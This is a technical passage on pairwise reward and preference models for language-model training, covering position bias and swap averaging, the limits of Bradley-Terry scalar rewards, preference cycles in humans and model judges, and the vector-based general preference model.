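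For text-generating judges, developers can build consistency into the reward. The 2026 survey of reward modeling describes training that rewards a judge both for choosing correctly and for giving the same verdict in both orders. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a judge without human labels, using verdicts that agree with the judge's other verdicts on the same pair, both current and from earlier rounds of training. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench from 78.6% to 80.3% when each pair was judged in a single order, and from 69.7% to 74.2% when the judge had to be right in both orders, so most of the benefit was in steadier verdicts. The tests were run at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token, so random sampling explains little of the difference between these figures.

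Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's stability to the random order used in its training. However, Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also uses written criteria but was trained without reinforcement learning, already had an average gap of only 2.5 points. Judging against explicit criteria may itself reduce the bias. No experiment trains the same judge with and without random order, so it is unclear how much the random order contributes.

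### Judging each pair in both orders

Swap averaging removes the remaining bias when the model is in use. It runs the model on (A, B) and on (B, A) and takes half the difference between the two log-odds, which is the preference as defined above. The symmetric part cancels exactly, whatever its size and direction on that pair. This includes bias from the answer format as well as from position, because a judge's tendency to answer "yes" or to choose the label A is the same in both runs.

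Pairwise-RL averages the probabilities instead of the log-odds. In the worked example, A wins with probability 0.80 in one order and 0.45 in the other, so the average is 0.63, compared with 0.65 from the log-odds. The two methods always pick the same winner, and both give exactly 50% for identical responses. Whenever there is both a preference and an order bias, averaging probabilities gives a result closer to 50%. PairRanker also uses both orders when it ranks candidates by its default method, so it needs 110 runs for 11 candidates instead of 55.

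Averaging over both orders leaves the antisymmetric part unchanged, and that part can also contain errors. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response in either position. If A is longer, 0.5 of the corrected score of 0.6 is length bias, and only 0.1 reflects anything else. Averaging doesn't remove this bias because it follows the longer response when the two are swapped, just as a genuine preference follows the preferred response.

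Averaging the scores from the two orders reduces random noise but doesn't eliminate it. If each log-odds score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Averaging two runs in the same order would reduce the noise by the same amount, so an improvement over a single run doesn't show that removing position bias caused it.

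Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tried to separate these effects in a related setting. Their text-generating judges scored one text at a time by choosing from a list of described grades, and they favoured certain positions in the list. Each text was judged ten times, with the list either in varied orders or in the same order every time. Across six judges and two datasets with human ratings, scores from carefully balanced orders agreed better with the human ratings than scores from a fixed order in 8 of 12 cases, and never did detectably worse. The gains came mainly with strongly biased judges. Simple random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

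The equal number of judgements makes this fairer than a comparison with a single run. But the judges ran at temperature 0 by default, where ten repeats of the same prompt give nearly identical judgements. Averaging may therefore have removed less noise from the fixed-order results than from the varied-order ones.

Swap averaging doubles the computation for every comparison, which is its main drawback, but not every pair needs the second run. If the first score favours one response by more than any plausible order bias, the corrected score will favour the same response. With text-generating judges, Vardasbi and colleagues varied the number of repetitions from case to case instead of fixing it, which cut model calls by 81% on average without losing accuracy.

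### Counting only verdicts that agree

Some language models return only text, so there are no probabilities to average. For these, one can count a win only when both orders produce the same winner, and give each candidate half a point when they disagree. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, used this rule to rank search results.

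This rule takes as much computation as averaging and discards the strength of each verdict. In the worked example the result is a tie, although the model favoured A much more strongly in one order than it favoured B in the other. The rule stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, the rule's accuracy is exactly the mean of the two single-order accuracies.

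Averaging probabilities can do better, because the more confident verdict wins when the two orders disagree. For the Pairwise-RL model, averaging was about one point more accurate than the better order on two of the three test sets, and as accurate as the better order on the third. The developers did not compare it with two runs in the same order. A classifier like PairRM outputs scores anyway, so there is no reason to discard them.

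The agreement rule makes more sense for selecting training data, where a developer can drop doubtful pairs and train on the rest. Xu, Liu and colleagues keep a pair for DPO training only if Rubric-ARM picks the same winner in both orders. The filter removes many close pairs, but those are the pairs from which a policy could learn finer distinctions.

### Models that are antisymmetric by construction

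Some model structures also make position bias impossible. In a scalar reward model, swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the difference between their rewards. The general preference model has the same property because it combines the two responses' vectors with a skew-symmetric operator. These models don't need a second run for each pair, but they don't compare the two texts directly.

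A joint model can keep that comparison if its developers define its output from the start as half the difference between its scores in the two orders. Training then adjusts the network using the corrected score, so no order bias remains. This requires two runs per pair, both in training and in use.

Even a model that reads one response at a time can be sensitive to position within the text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of reward models on texts that list several answer options. Accuracy varied by 2 to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared, and a DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option. PairRM is also built on DeBERTa, but the test doesn't show which of two responses PairRM would favour, because the options were all within a single text. Swapping two whole responses leaves the order inside each one unchanged, so neither averaging over both orders nor an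 antisymmetric design removes this bias.

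## What a pairwise model can express that a single score cannot

Without position bias, a joint pairwise model gives one log-odds score to each pair of responses to a prompt. With enough capacity, it can set each score to any value, independently of the others. A scalar reward model is more constrained because each score must be the difference between the two responses' rewards.

### The triangle condition

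Let s(A, B) be the log-odds score for A against B. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals r(A) − r(B), so the scores around a triangle of responses add up to zero:

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0

Conversely, if every triangle in a table sums to zero, we can construct rewards that reproduce the whole table by giving A a reward of 0 and every other response X the reward s(X, A). For any two other responses X and Y, the triangle condition makes s(X, Y) equal to s(X, A) − s(Y, A), which is the difference between their rewards.

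Checking triangles is enough only if every pair has a score. Suppose people compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. These comparisons contain no triangle, yet each response could beat the next with probability 0.7. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) describes such longer cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general rule that rewards exist if and only if the scores sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

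Only differences in reward matter under Bradley-Terry, so n responses have n − 1 free numbers, while an arbitrary antisymmetric table of pairwise scores has n(n − 1)/2. For ten responses, that is 9 compared with 45. A joint pairwise model can in principle set all 45 independently, and Zhang and colleagues proved that GPM can too if its vectors have enough dimensions. The difference appears only with three or more responses, because with two, both kinds of model have one free number.

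### A cycle, and two cases without one

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, and the three sum to 2.54, whereas differences between single rewards would sum to zero around the cycle. The best-fitting rewards match each response's average win rate. Every response wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three average 50% and receive equal rewards.

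The scalar model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.611. A scalar model could instead rank the responses A, B, C and get two of the three majorities right, but never all three, and its loss would be higher. For example, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 raise the loss to 0.754 because the prediction for C against A is then wrong by a wide margin.

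A single score can also misrepresent preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability only 0.6, perhaps because A and C are so different that readers find them hard to compare. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C. But Bradley-Terry adds the log-odds of the first two pairs, 2.20 each, which implies that A beats C with probability 0.988. The scores that best fit all three pairs predict 0.68 for each of the first two and 0.82 for A against C. They preserve the order, but they give the most one-sided prediction to the pair that is actually closest.

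A scalar model can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players, A, B and C, where A narrowly beats both B and C, and B easily beats C. If A beats each of them with probability 0.55 and B beats C with probability 0.95, the best-fitting rewards rank B first.

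Each cell in the table below gives the true value first and the value from the best scalar fit second. All three pairs are compared equally often. For the log loss, the first number is the lowest any model could reach.

| | Cycle | A and C hard to compare | A narrowly beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.39 |
| B beats C | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.79 |
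| A beats C | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.71 |
| Log loss | 0.611 / 0.693 | 0.441 / 0.575 | 0.525 / 0.595 |

The scalar model loses more in the second example (0.134) than in the cycle (0.082), so Bradley-Terry can fit a dataset poorly even when the data contain no cycles.

Xing explains how the pattern in the last column can arise from limited attention. In this account, the log-odds of a verdict equal the real difference in quality multiplied by how well the reader can perceive it. If A is a long technical answer, readers may struggle to compare it with the others, so it wins only slightly more than half the time even though it is much better. B and C may be short answers that are easy to compare, so B beats C by a wide margin even though the difference in quality is smaller. Every majority is correct, but a scalar model fits A's narrow wins as small differences in quality and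 ranks B first.

A pairwise model would reproduce these verdicts and put A ahead of B, even if inattention had led readers to the wrong answer. Xing also proves that verdicts alone are not enough to tell a small difference from a large one that readers overlook, so a more flexible model doesn't solve this problem.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Bradley-Terry fixes A's exact probability against C once the other two probabilities are known. A weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, only sets a minimum. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then

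P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

In the second example the minimum is 0.9, so 0.6 violates the assumption. But 0.6 satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time, while the cycle violates both assumptions.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that strong stochastic transitivity holds for every model that gives each item a score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the higher total. Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model, which uses Gaussian noise, both work this way. No model in this family can therefore fit the second example, so replacing Bradley-Terry's logistic function with a different curve wouldn't help.

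Even when strong stochastic transitivity holds, a single score may not be enough. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel, and otherwise chooses mostly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 0.75, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 0.625. If each car had a single score, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would be wider than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both would make car 1's lead over car 3 wider than car 2's lead over car 4. But car 2's lead is the wider one, since it goes 12 kilometres further on a litre than car 4 and so always beats it, while car 1 beats car 3 with probability 0.875.

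Responses also differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, tone and length. A reader may switch from one criterion to another when a difference becomes large enough. Shah and colleagues cite choice experiments whose data were inconsistent with the single-score models but usually satisfied strong stochastic transitivity.

### How the other responses change a reward

When no Bradley-Terry rewards fit every pair, the best-fitting rewards depend on which pairs the dataset contains. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss measures the mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The model therefore fits common pairs better at the expense of rare ones.

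Munos and colleagues prove that when both responses in each training pair come from one policy, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win probability against that policy. In the cycle above, suppose the policy generates C half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. B usually beats C, so B's average rises to 0.55, while C's stays at 0.50 and A's falls to 0.45. The best-fitting rewards are now 0.20 for B, 0 for C and −0.20 for A. The scalar model predicts that B beats A with probability 0.60, although people still choose A over B 70% of the time. If the policy generated A half the time instead, and B and C a quarter each, C would have the highest reward.

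A pairwise model avoids this shift if it has enough data and can represent the probabilities perfectly. Munos and colleagues expect this to help developers who alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons. These developers would have to retrain a scalar model each time the policy changed, but they could keep a pairwise model and continue training it on the new pairs.

A real pairwise model has limited capacity, so it has to compromise between pairs just as a scalar model does, although it may need to compromise less. Its training data is also limited, so it may judge unfamiliar responses poorly, which a policy soon starts to produce during training.

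Developers can also build a dataset that satisfies Bradley-Terry. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate sources. For example, a strong language model could write all the chosen responses and a weak one all the rejected ones. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. A scalar model can represent such data perfectly, but it learns which language model probably wrote a response, and that may differ from what people prefer.

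### The cost of extra freedom

A model that can represent more patterns can also fit more noise. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) analyze this effect in a simple case where a scalar reward is correct and every pair of K responses receives the same number of verdicts. One method estimates each pair's preference probability from that pair's verdicts alone. The other estimates a reward for each response from all its comparisons and predicts the probabilities from the differences between rewards.

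With 100 verdicts per pair, their formulas give these upper bounds on the largest error in any probability, each holding with 95% confidence:

| Number of responses | Each pair estimated separately | One reward per response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The reward method improves as responses are added because each reward draws on more comparisons. For large K, the error bound for separate estimates is roughly √K times as large. Formenti and colleagues argue that a policy in training could exploit the larger errors. The bounds are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

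Game results show the same trade-off. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested Bradley-Terry on eight datasets, mostly of games, and rejected it for all eight. The paper then compared ways of predicting each result from earlier ones. Elo, the chess rating system, keeps one score per player. Elo2k gives each player a vector, much as GPM does for responses, and the pairwise method uses the past win rate for each pair of players. The table shows the average log loss for three of the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the players are language models, and users vote on their answers.

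| Dataset | Players | Average games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | about 7,000 | 52 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

In tennis, most pairs of players have rarely or never met, so pairwise win rates are nearly useless. The richer methods do better on the Hearthstone data, where 27 decks play thousands of games each. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into the error of the best possible model of each kind and the error added by learning that model from data. Elo's best possible model has a larger error, but it takes less data to learn.

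Chatbot Arena has even more comparisons per player, yet Elo still does slightly better, probably because a single score fits these votes almost perfectly. In a smaller set of Arena votes, Xing found a statistically significant departure from Bradley-Terry, but the best scalar fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with 0.119 bits for the 0.7 cycle. However, Arena scores average over many prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well one score fits several responses to the same prompt.

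One reply to the worry about noise is that a model can share information between comparisons without using a single score. Shah and colleagues prove that any table with strong stochastic transitivity can be estimated almost as accurately as a Bradley-Terry table, even from one verdict per pair, so dropping additivity requires little extra data. But the best estimator known has to search through all possible rankings, which is impractical for more than a few items. And under weak stochastic transitivity, no method can guarantee much better accuracy than with no assumption at all.

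The other reply is that a neural network doesn't store a separate estimate for each pair. A joint pairwise model and a scalar reward model built on the same language model have nearly the same number of parameters, and both apply what they learn from one prompt to others. The counts of 9 and 45 describe the tables the models can produce for ten responses, not how many parameters they learn. In the experiments that held the base network and training data fixed, joint models were usually about as accurate as scalar ones or better, so overfitting was not a serious problem there.

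Those experiments don't show that joint models benefited from breaking the triangle condition, either. Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so they have no triangles. A scalar model with enough capacity could fit every prompt in them exactly. Any advantage of the joint model on such data must come from how it learns or generalises.

### When the extra information changes the choice

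More accurate probabilities don't always lead to a better choice of response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to find the best one. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the scalar fit gets every probability wrong but still picks A. In the cycle, a pairwise model predicts each verdict as accurately as possible, but no response beats both others, so accurate predictions alone don't determine which to choose.

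A narrowly beats both rivals, but B has the higher average win rate, 0.70 against 0.55, so the choice between them depends on the selection rule. Tang and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks items by their average win rate when all pairs occur equally often and data are unlimited. Someone who selects the candidate with the highest average win rate will therefore choose B even with a perfect pairwise model, just as the scalar fit does. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, the average also gives the correct order, so the two kinds of model agree with each other and with the majority preference in each pair.

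A pairwise model can still do better under this rule because it averages over the actual candidates. After training on responses from the policy that produced C half the time, the scalar model would rank B first among the three candidates in the cycle, while a pairwise model would correctly rate all three as tied.

Maximizing average reward and maximizing win probability can produce different policies even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose the policy must write A exactly twice as often as B. One policy that meets this constraint writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. Another always writes C, for an average of 0.69. The first policy has the higher average reward, but the second beats it 50.5% of the time. B's high reward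 raises the first policy's average a great deal, but each comparison counts as only one win, however large the difference in reward. A strong KL penalty can create a similar constraint in practice by keeping the proportions of some responses close to those in the reference policy.

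## Whether real preferences contain cycles

The ability to represent cycles is useful only if real verdicts contain them. Cycles can come from a single judge who weighs several criteria, or from a group of judges, even if each judge ranks the responses consistently.

### How cycles arise

Suppose a judge compares three responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity. From best to worst, the judge ranks them A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. If the judge picks whichever response is better on more criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Zhang and colleagues used conflicts between four rating criteria to build cyclic test data for GPM. A judge who instead adds up the criterion scores with fixed weights can't produce a cycle, because each response gets a single total score.

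Groups of people can produce the same pattern, and this is known as Condorcet's paradox. Each voter in the table has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Voter | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, when there are no ties, a scalar reward can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also simulated how common cycles are and found that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce one. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, so this figure isn't an estimate for real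 people.

Another of their theorems assumes at least three voters, each of whom ranks the responses at random from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its hidden strength. If the strengths stay within fixed bounds, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Under this model, the chance that a random voter ranks A above B is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so the cycles come from polling only a few voters. Polling enough people would remove them for any fixed set of responses with different strengths. The theorem is therefore better evidence about small panels of annotators than about whole populations.

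Consistent voters can't produce every cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mix of rankings

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The three voters above are exactly at the limit, since their three probabilities of 2/3 add up to 2. The probabilities of 0.7 in the previous section's cycle add up to 2.1, so no group of consistent people could produce it. For the judge who counts criteria, the sum is 3. The inequality can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, consistent voters must prefer A to C with probability at least 0.8, so they couldn't produce the earlier example with 0.6 either.

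### Cycles in people's choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether individual people make cyclic choices between gambles. In a version with prizes in 2007 dollars, the first of five gambles offers a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00. Each later gamble raises the chance by 1/24 and lowers the prize by $1.40. Someone might choose the larger prize when the chances differ by 2/24 or less, and the better chance when they differ by more. That person would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the fourth, and the fourth to the first.

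Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices fitted this pattern. Each student then chose a gamble from each of the ten pairs 20 times, over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had cyclic preferences, because the gambles they chose more often within each pair formed cycles that chance didn't explain.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that one person's repeated choices can produce Condorcet's paradox. They imagine an academic who always meets a student at the nearest of three places, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking of the places has no cycle on any one day, but over many weeks she chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with probability 2/3.

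Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether each person's choices could come from a mix of consistent rankings. With five gambles, this is possible exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, but the violation was statistically significant for only one and borderline for another. The researchers then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 datasets violated the inequality significantly, both from the same student.

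In the model that fitted the data, people are consistent at any moment, but their ranking changes between choices. So these results don't show that each person has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. The test could also miss small violations. It detected 77% of simulated violations, but the simulation drew them at random from all possible patterns of choice, many of which are far from consistent.

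*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) found more evidence of cycles by reanalysing Tversky's data and four later experiments. It fitted two models that allow cycles. One has a threshold like the rule above, and the other weighs the difference in odds against the difference in prize. For about 30% of the 116 participants (35% in a Bayesian analysis), the best-fitting model was one of these, with settings that imply a majority cycle. The fitted model also violated the triangle inequality for 16% of participants (23% in the Bayesian analysis).

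They also used some of each person's choices to predict whether the rest of that person's choices would show cycles. A model with cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to show cycles, but for only 4 of 31 others. Random mistakes would not be so predictable. Still, Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles, so these percentages probably overstate how common cycles are in everyday choices.

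There seems to be no published estimate of how often people's verdicts on language-model responses form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but reports cycle rates only for model judges. Nearly all of these preferences come from vote scores on forum comments, and scores can't form a cycle. An annotator who ranks a list of responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, can't produce one either.

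A proper estimate of how often real preferences contain cycles would need repeated verdicts on all three pairs among three responses. With one verdict per pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so people choosing at random between equally good responses would appear to have cyclic preferences 25% of the time.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Researchers have measured cycles more often in language-model judges, because collecting many verdicts from them is cheap. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. For each prompt, a judge compared three language models' responses in pairs, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of each pair.

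GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on which three models it was judging. The rate was highest when the three were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% that random verdicts would give. GPT-3.5-Turbo also changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts when the responses swapped places. Its cycles probably come mostly from noise and position bias.

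Position bias explains some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles too. Cycles were more common when swapping the order of the responses changed its probabilities more, and averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than using a random order. But some cycles remained on prompts where all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

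When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 language models. A leaderboard can therefore look consistent even if the verdicts on individual prompts are not.

Other judges have cycle rates in a similar range. On long answers, Jahan and colleagues measured 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B. These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Jahan and colleagues leave out triples where the middle response wins both of its comparisons, which raises the percentage.

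### One noisy ranking or several

A judge with a single underlying ranking could still produce occasional cycles through random error. Chawla and colleagues tested whether such error was enough to explain the inconsistencies of seven open models, including some from 2026. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The driving dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. None of the tasks involved judging responses to prompts. Each model saw every pair several times in both orders and under four prompt wordings.

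The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which a single score with independent random noise always satisfies. It orders each triple by average win rate, so that A has the highest and C the lowest, and calculates

deficit = the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C), minus P(A beats C)

A negative result counts as zero. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the deficit is 0.3. Chawla and colleagues averaged the deficit over all triples; 50 items give 19,600 triples.

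Random variation produces some deficit even if the model has only one ranking. To find out how much, they fitted a curve in which the win probability depends only on the gap between two items' average win rates and never falls as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve, each with the original number of comparisons. They rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking if hardly any simulated deficits were as large as the observed one.

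Chawla and colleagues rejected transitivity for nearly every model and task. Their main analysis combined four wordings, so the violations could have come from combining different rankings, one for each wording. They therefore repeated the test separately for each wording and presentation order, and the violations were still significant. This makes differences between wordings an unlikely cause, but it is weaker evidence against position bias, which doesn't cancel out within a single order.

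Some violations were tiny. The average deficit exceeded the simulated one by only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, compared with 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the driving dilemmas. A violation is not necessarily a cycle, but GPT-OSS 20B produced a clear cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another of them from answer to answer. They describe this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

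P(A beats B) = sum over k of π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ( r_k(A) − r_k(B) ) ]

Here π_k is how often the judge uses ranking k, r_k gives the scores in that ranking, and α_k is the chance that the judge ignores the scores and picks at random. Suppose a judge uses the three voters' rankings equally often and never picks at random. Each ranking assigns scores of 4, 0 and −4 from best to worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.65. A mixture of scalar models can therefore produce a cycle even though none of its components can.

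The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the driving dilemmas and half-lives. It found three rankings in human answers to the driving dilemmas. The most common, with a weight of 59%, favours children and pregnant women. The second, at 26%, favours law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers fitted a single ranking similar to the first.

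But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture also reduced to a single ranking, so it doesn't explain the violations. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess deficit was 0.077, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could be mistaken for several rankings. If the noise in two items' scores is correlated, the outcome of a comparison depends on more than the gap between their scores.

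### Which model suits which explanation

A joint pairwise model or GPM can reproduce a cycle whatever its cause, even if it came from a judge's mistakes. Whether that is desirable depends on the cause.

If cycles are errors, a scalar model helps by smoothing them out. City populations have one correct order, so any cycle in a model's comparisons of them must involve a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is the 19th-largest US city. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as errors and filters them out of the data used to train judges. But a cycle of three verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong, since reversing any one of them gives a consistent ranking. Filtering can also remove genuine disagreement on questions that have no correct answer.

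If cycles come from combining several legitimate rankings, a mixture of scalar models is an alternative to a cyclic model. It can reproduce the group's cycle and show which preferences belong together, so a developer could serve groups of users differently. A model that learns only the overall probabilities loses this information. The rankings can be hard to recover, though. If half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The result would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Knowing which verdicts came from the same person helps tell these populations apart.

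A mixture of consistent rankings can't reproduce cycles that break the triangle inequality, such as those of a judge who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. Modeling each criterion separately makes more sense in that case. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, asked a language-model judge for a separate verdict on each criterion and found fewer cycles, though some remained. One scalar model per criterion would therefore still miss some of the judge's preferences. Their training method keeps a pairwise preference probability for each criterion and, on each prompt, improves the policy on the criterion where it does worst.

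## Models that embed each response as a vector

Like a joint pairwise model, the general preference model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues can reproduce cyclic preferences, but it runs the network only once per response.

### From a response to a score

GPM starts from a generative language model such as Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Like a scalar reward model, it adds a small layer, but this layer outputs a short vector instead of one number. The vector has an even number of entries, 2k, and Zhang and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6 and 8. The model then rescales the vector to length 1.

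The entries form k pairs, and each pair is a point in its own plane. To compare responses i and j, GPM rotates the vector v_i by 90 degrees counterclockwise in every plane, multiplies its entries by the matching entries of v_j, and adds up the products:

s(i, j) = ⟨R v_i, v_j⟩

The matrix R performs the rotation. For k = 1 its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and for larger k it repeats this 2-by-2 block along its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. If v_i has entries (a_i, b_i) in some plane, the rotated entries are (−b_i, a_i), so that plane contributes a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j to the score. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of every plane's contribution, and therefore of the score, which makes position bias impossible. A matrix that produces this sign reversal is called skew-symmetric.

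R stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that any skew-symmetric matrix that preserves the length of vectors is R in rotated coordinates, so the model can learn the rotation in the layer that outputs the vectors instead of changing R.

The planes don't all count equally. A second small layer takes the network's internal vector at the end of the prompt and outputs a non-negative weight λ for each plane, which multiplies the corresponding block of R:

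s(i, j) = sum over planes l of λ_l × ( a_il × b_jl − b_il × a_jl )

In the code released on the model card *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)*, the weights for a prompt add up to 1. Computing them requires no extra run of the network. Each token in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the internal vector at the end of the prompt is the same whichever response follows.

Zhang and colleagues hope that different planes will capture different aspects of quality, such as correctness and style, and that the weights will adapt to the prompt. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained a GPM with three planes, which they describe as roughly contrasting helpfulness with verbosity, factual accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness. The training loss doesn't assign meanings to the planes, though. Rotating all the vectors in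 one plane by the same angle leaves every score unchanged, so a single vector entry can't be read as a rating for anything.

The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the score in place of the difference in rewards:

loss = −log σ( s(chosen, rejected) / τ )

Because the vectors have unit length and the weights add up to 1, s stays between −1 and 1. Without the constant τ, no preference probability could exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. Dividing s by τ, which is 0.1, extends the range of the log-odds to between −10 and 10.

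### Preferences as angles

With two dimensions there is only one plane, and its weight is always 1. Each response is then a point on a circle at some angle θ, with the vector (cos θ, sin θ), and the score simplifies to

s(i, j) = sin( θ_j − θ_i )

A response therefore beats every response that lies less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from it. The score is highest at 90 degrees and falls to zero at 180, so responses at opposite points of the circle tie, as identical ones do.

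If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of sin(120°), or 0.866. C beats A because A lies another 120 degrees counterclockwise from C. If we use these scores directly as log-odds, each preference in the cycle has a probability of 0.70. Dividing them by the τ of 0.1 used in training raises the log-odds to 8.66 and each probability to 0.9998.

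GPM can also reproduce the Bradley-Terry model if the vectors may have any length. Give each response the vector (r, c), where r is its reward and c is the same positive constant for all responses. Then

s(i, j) = r_i × c − c × r_j = c × ( r_i − r_j )

With c = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry score. All these vectors end on a horizontal line above the origin, so their angles are between 0 and 180 degrees. Cycles cannot occur, because a cycle would have to go all the way around the circle.

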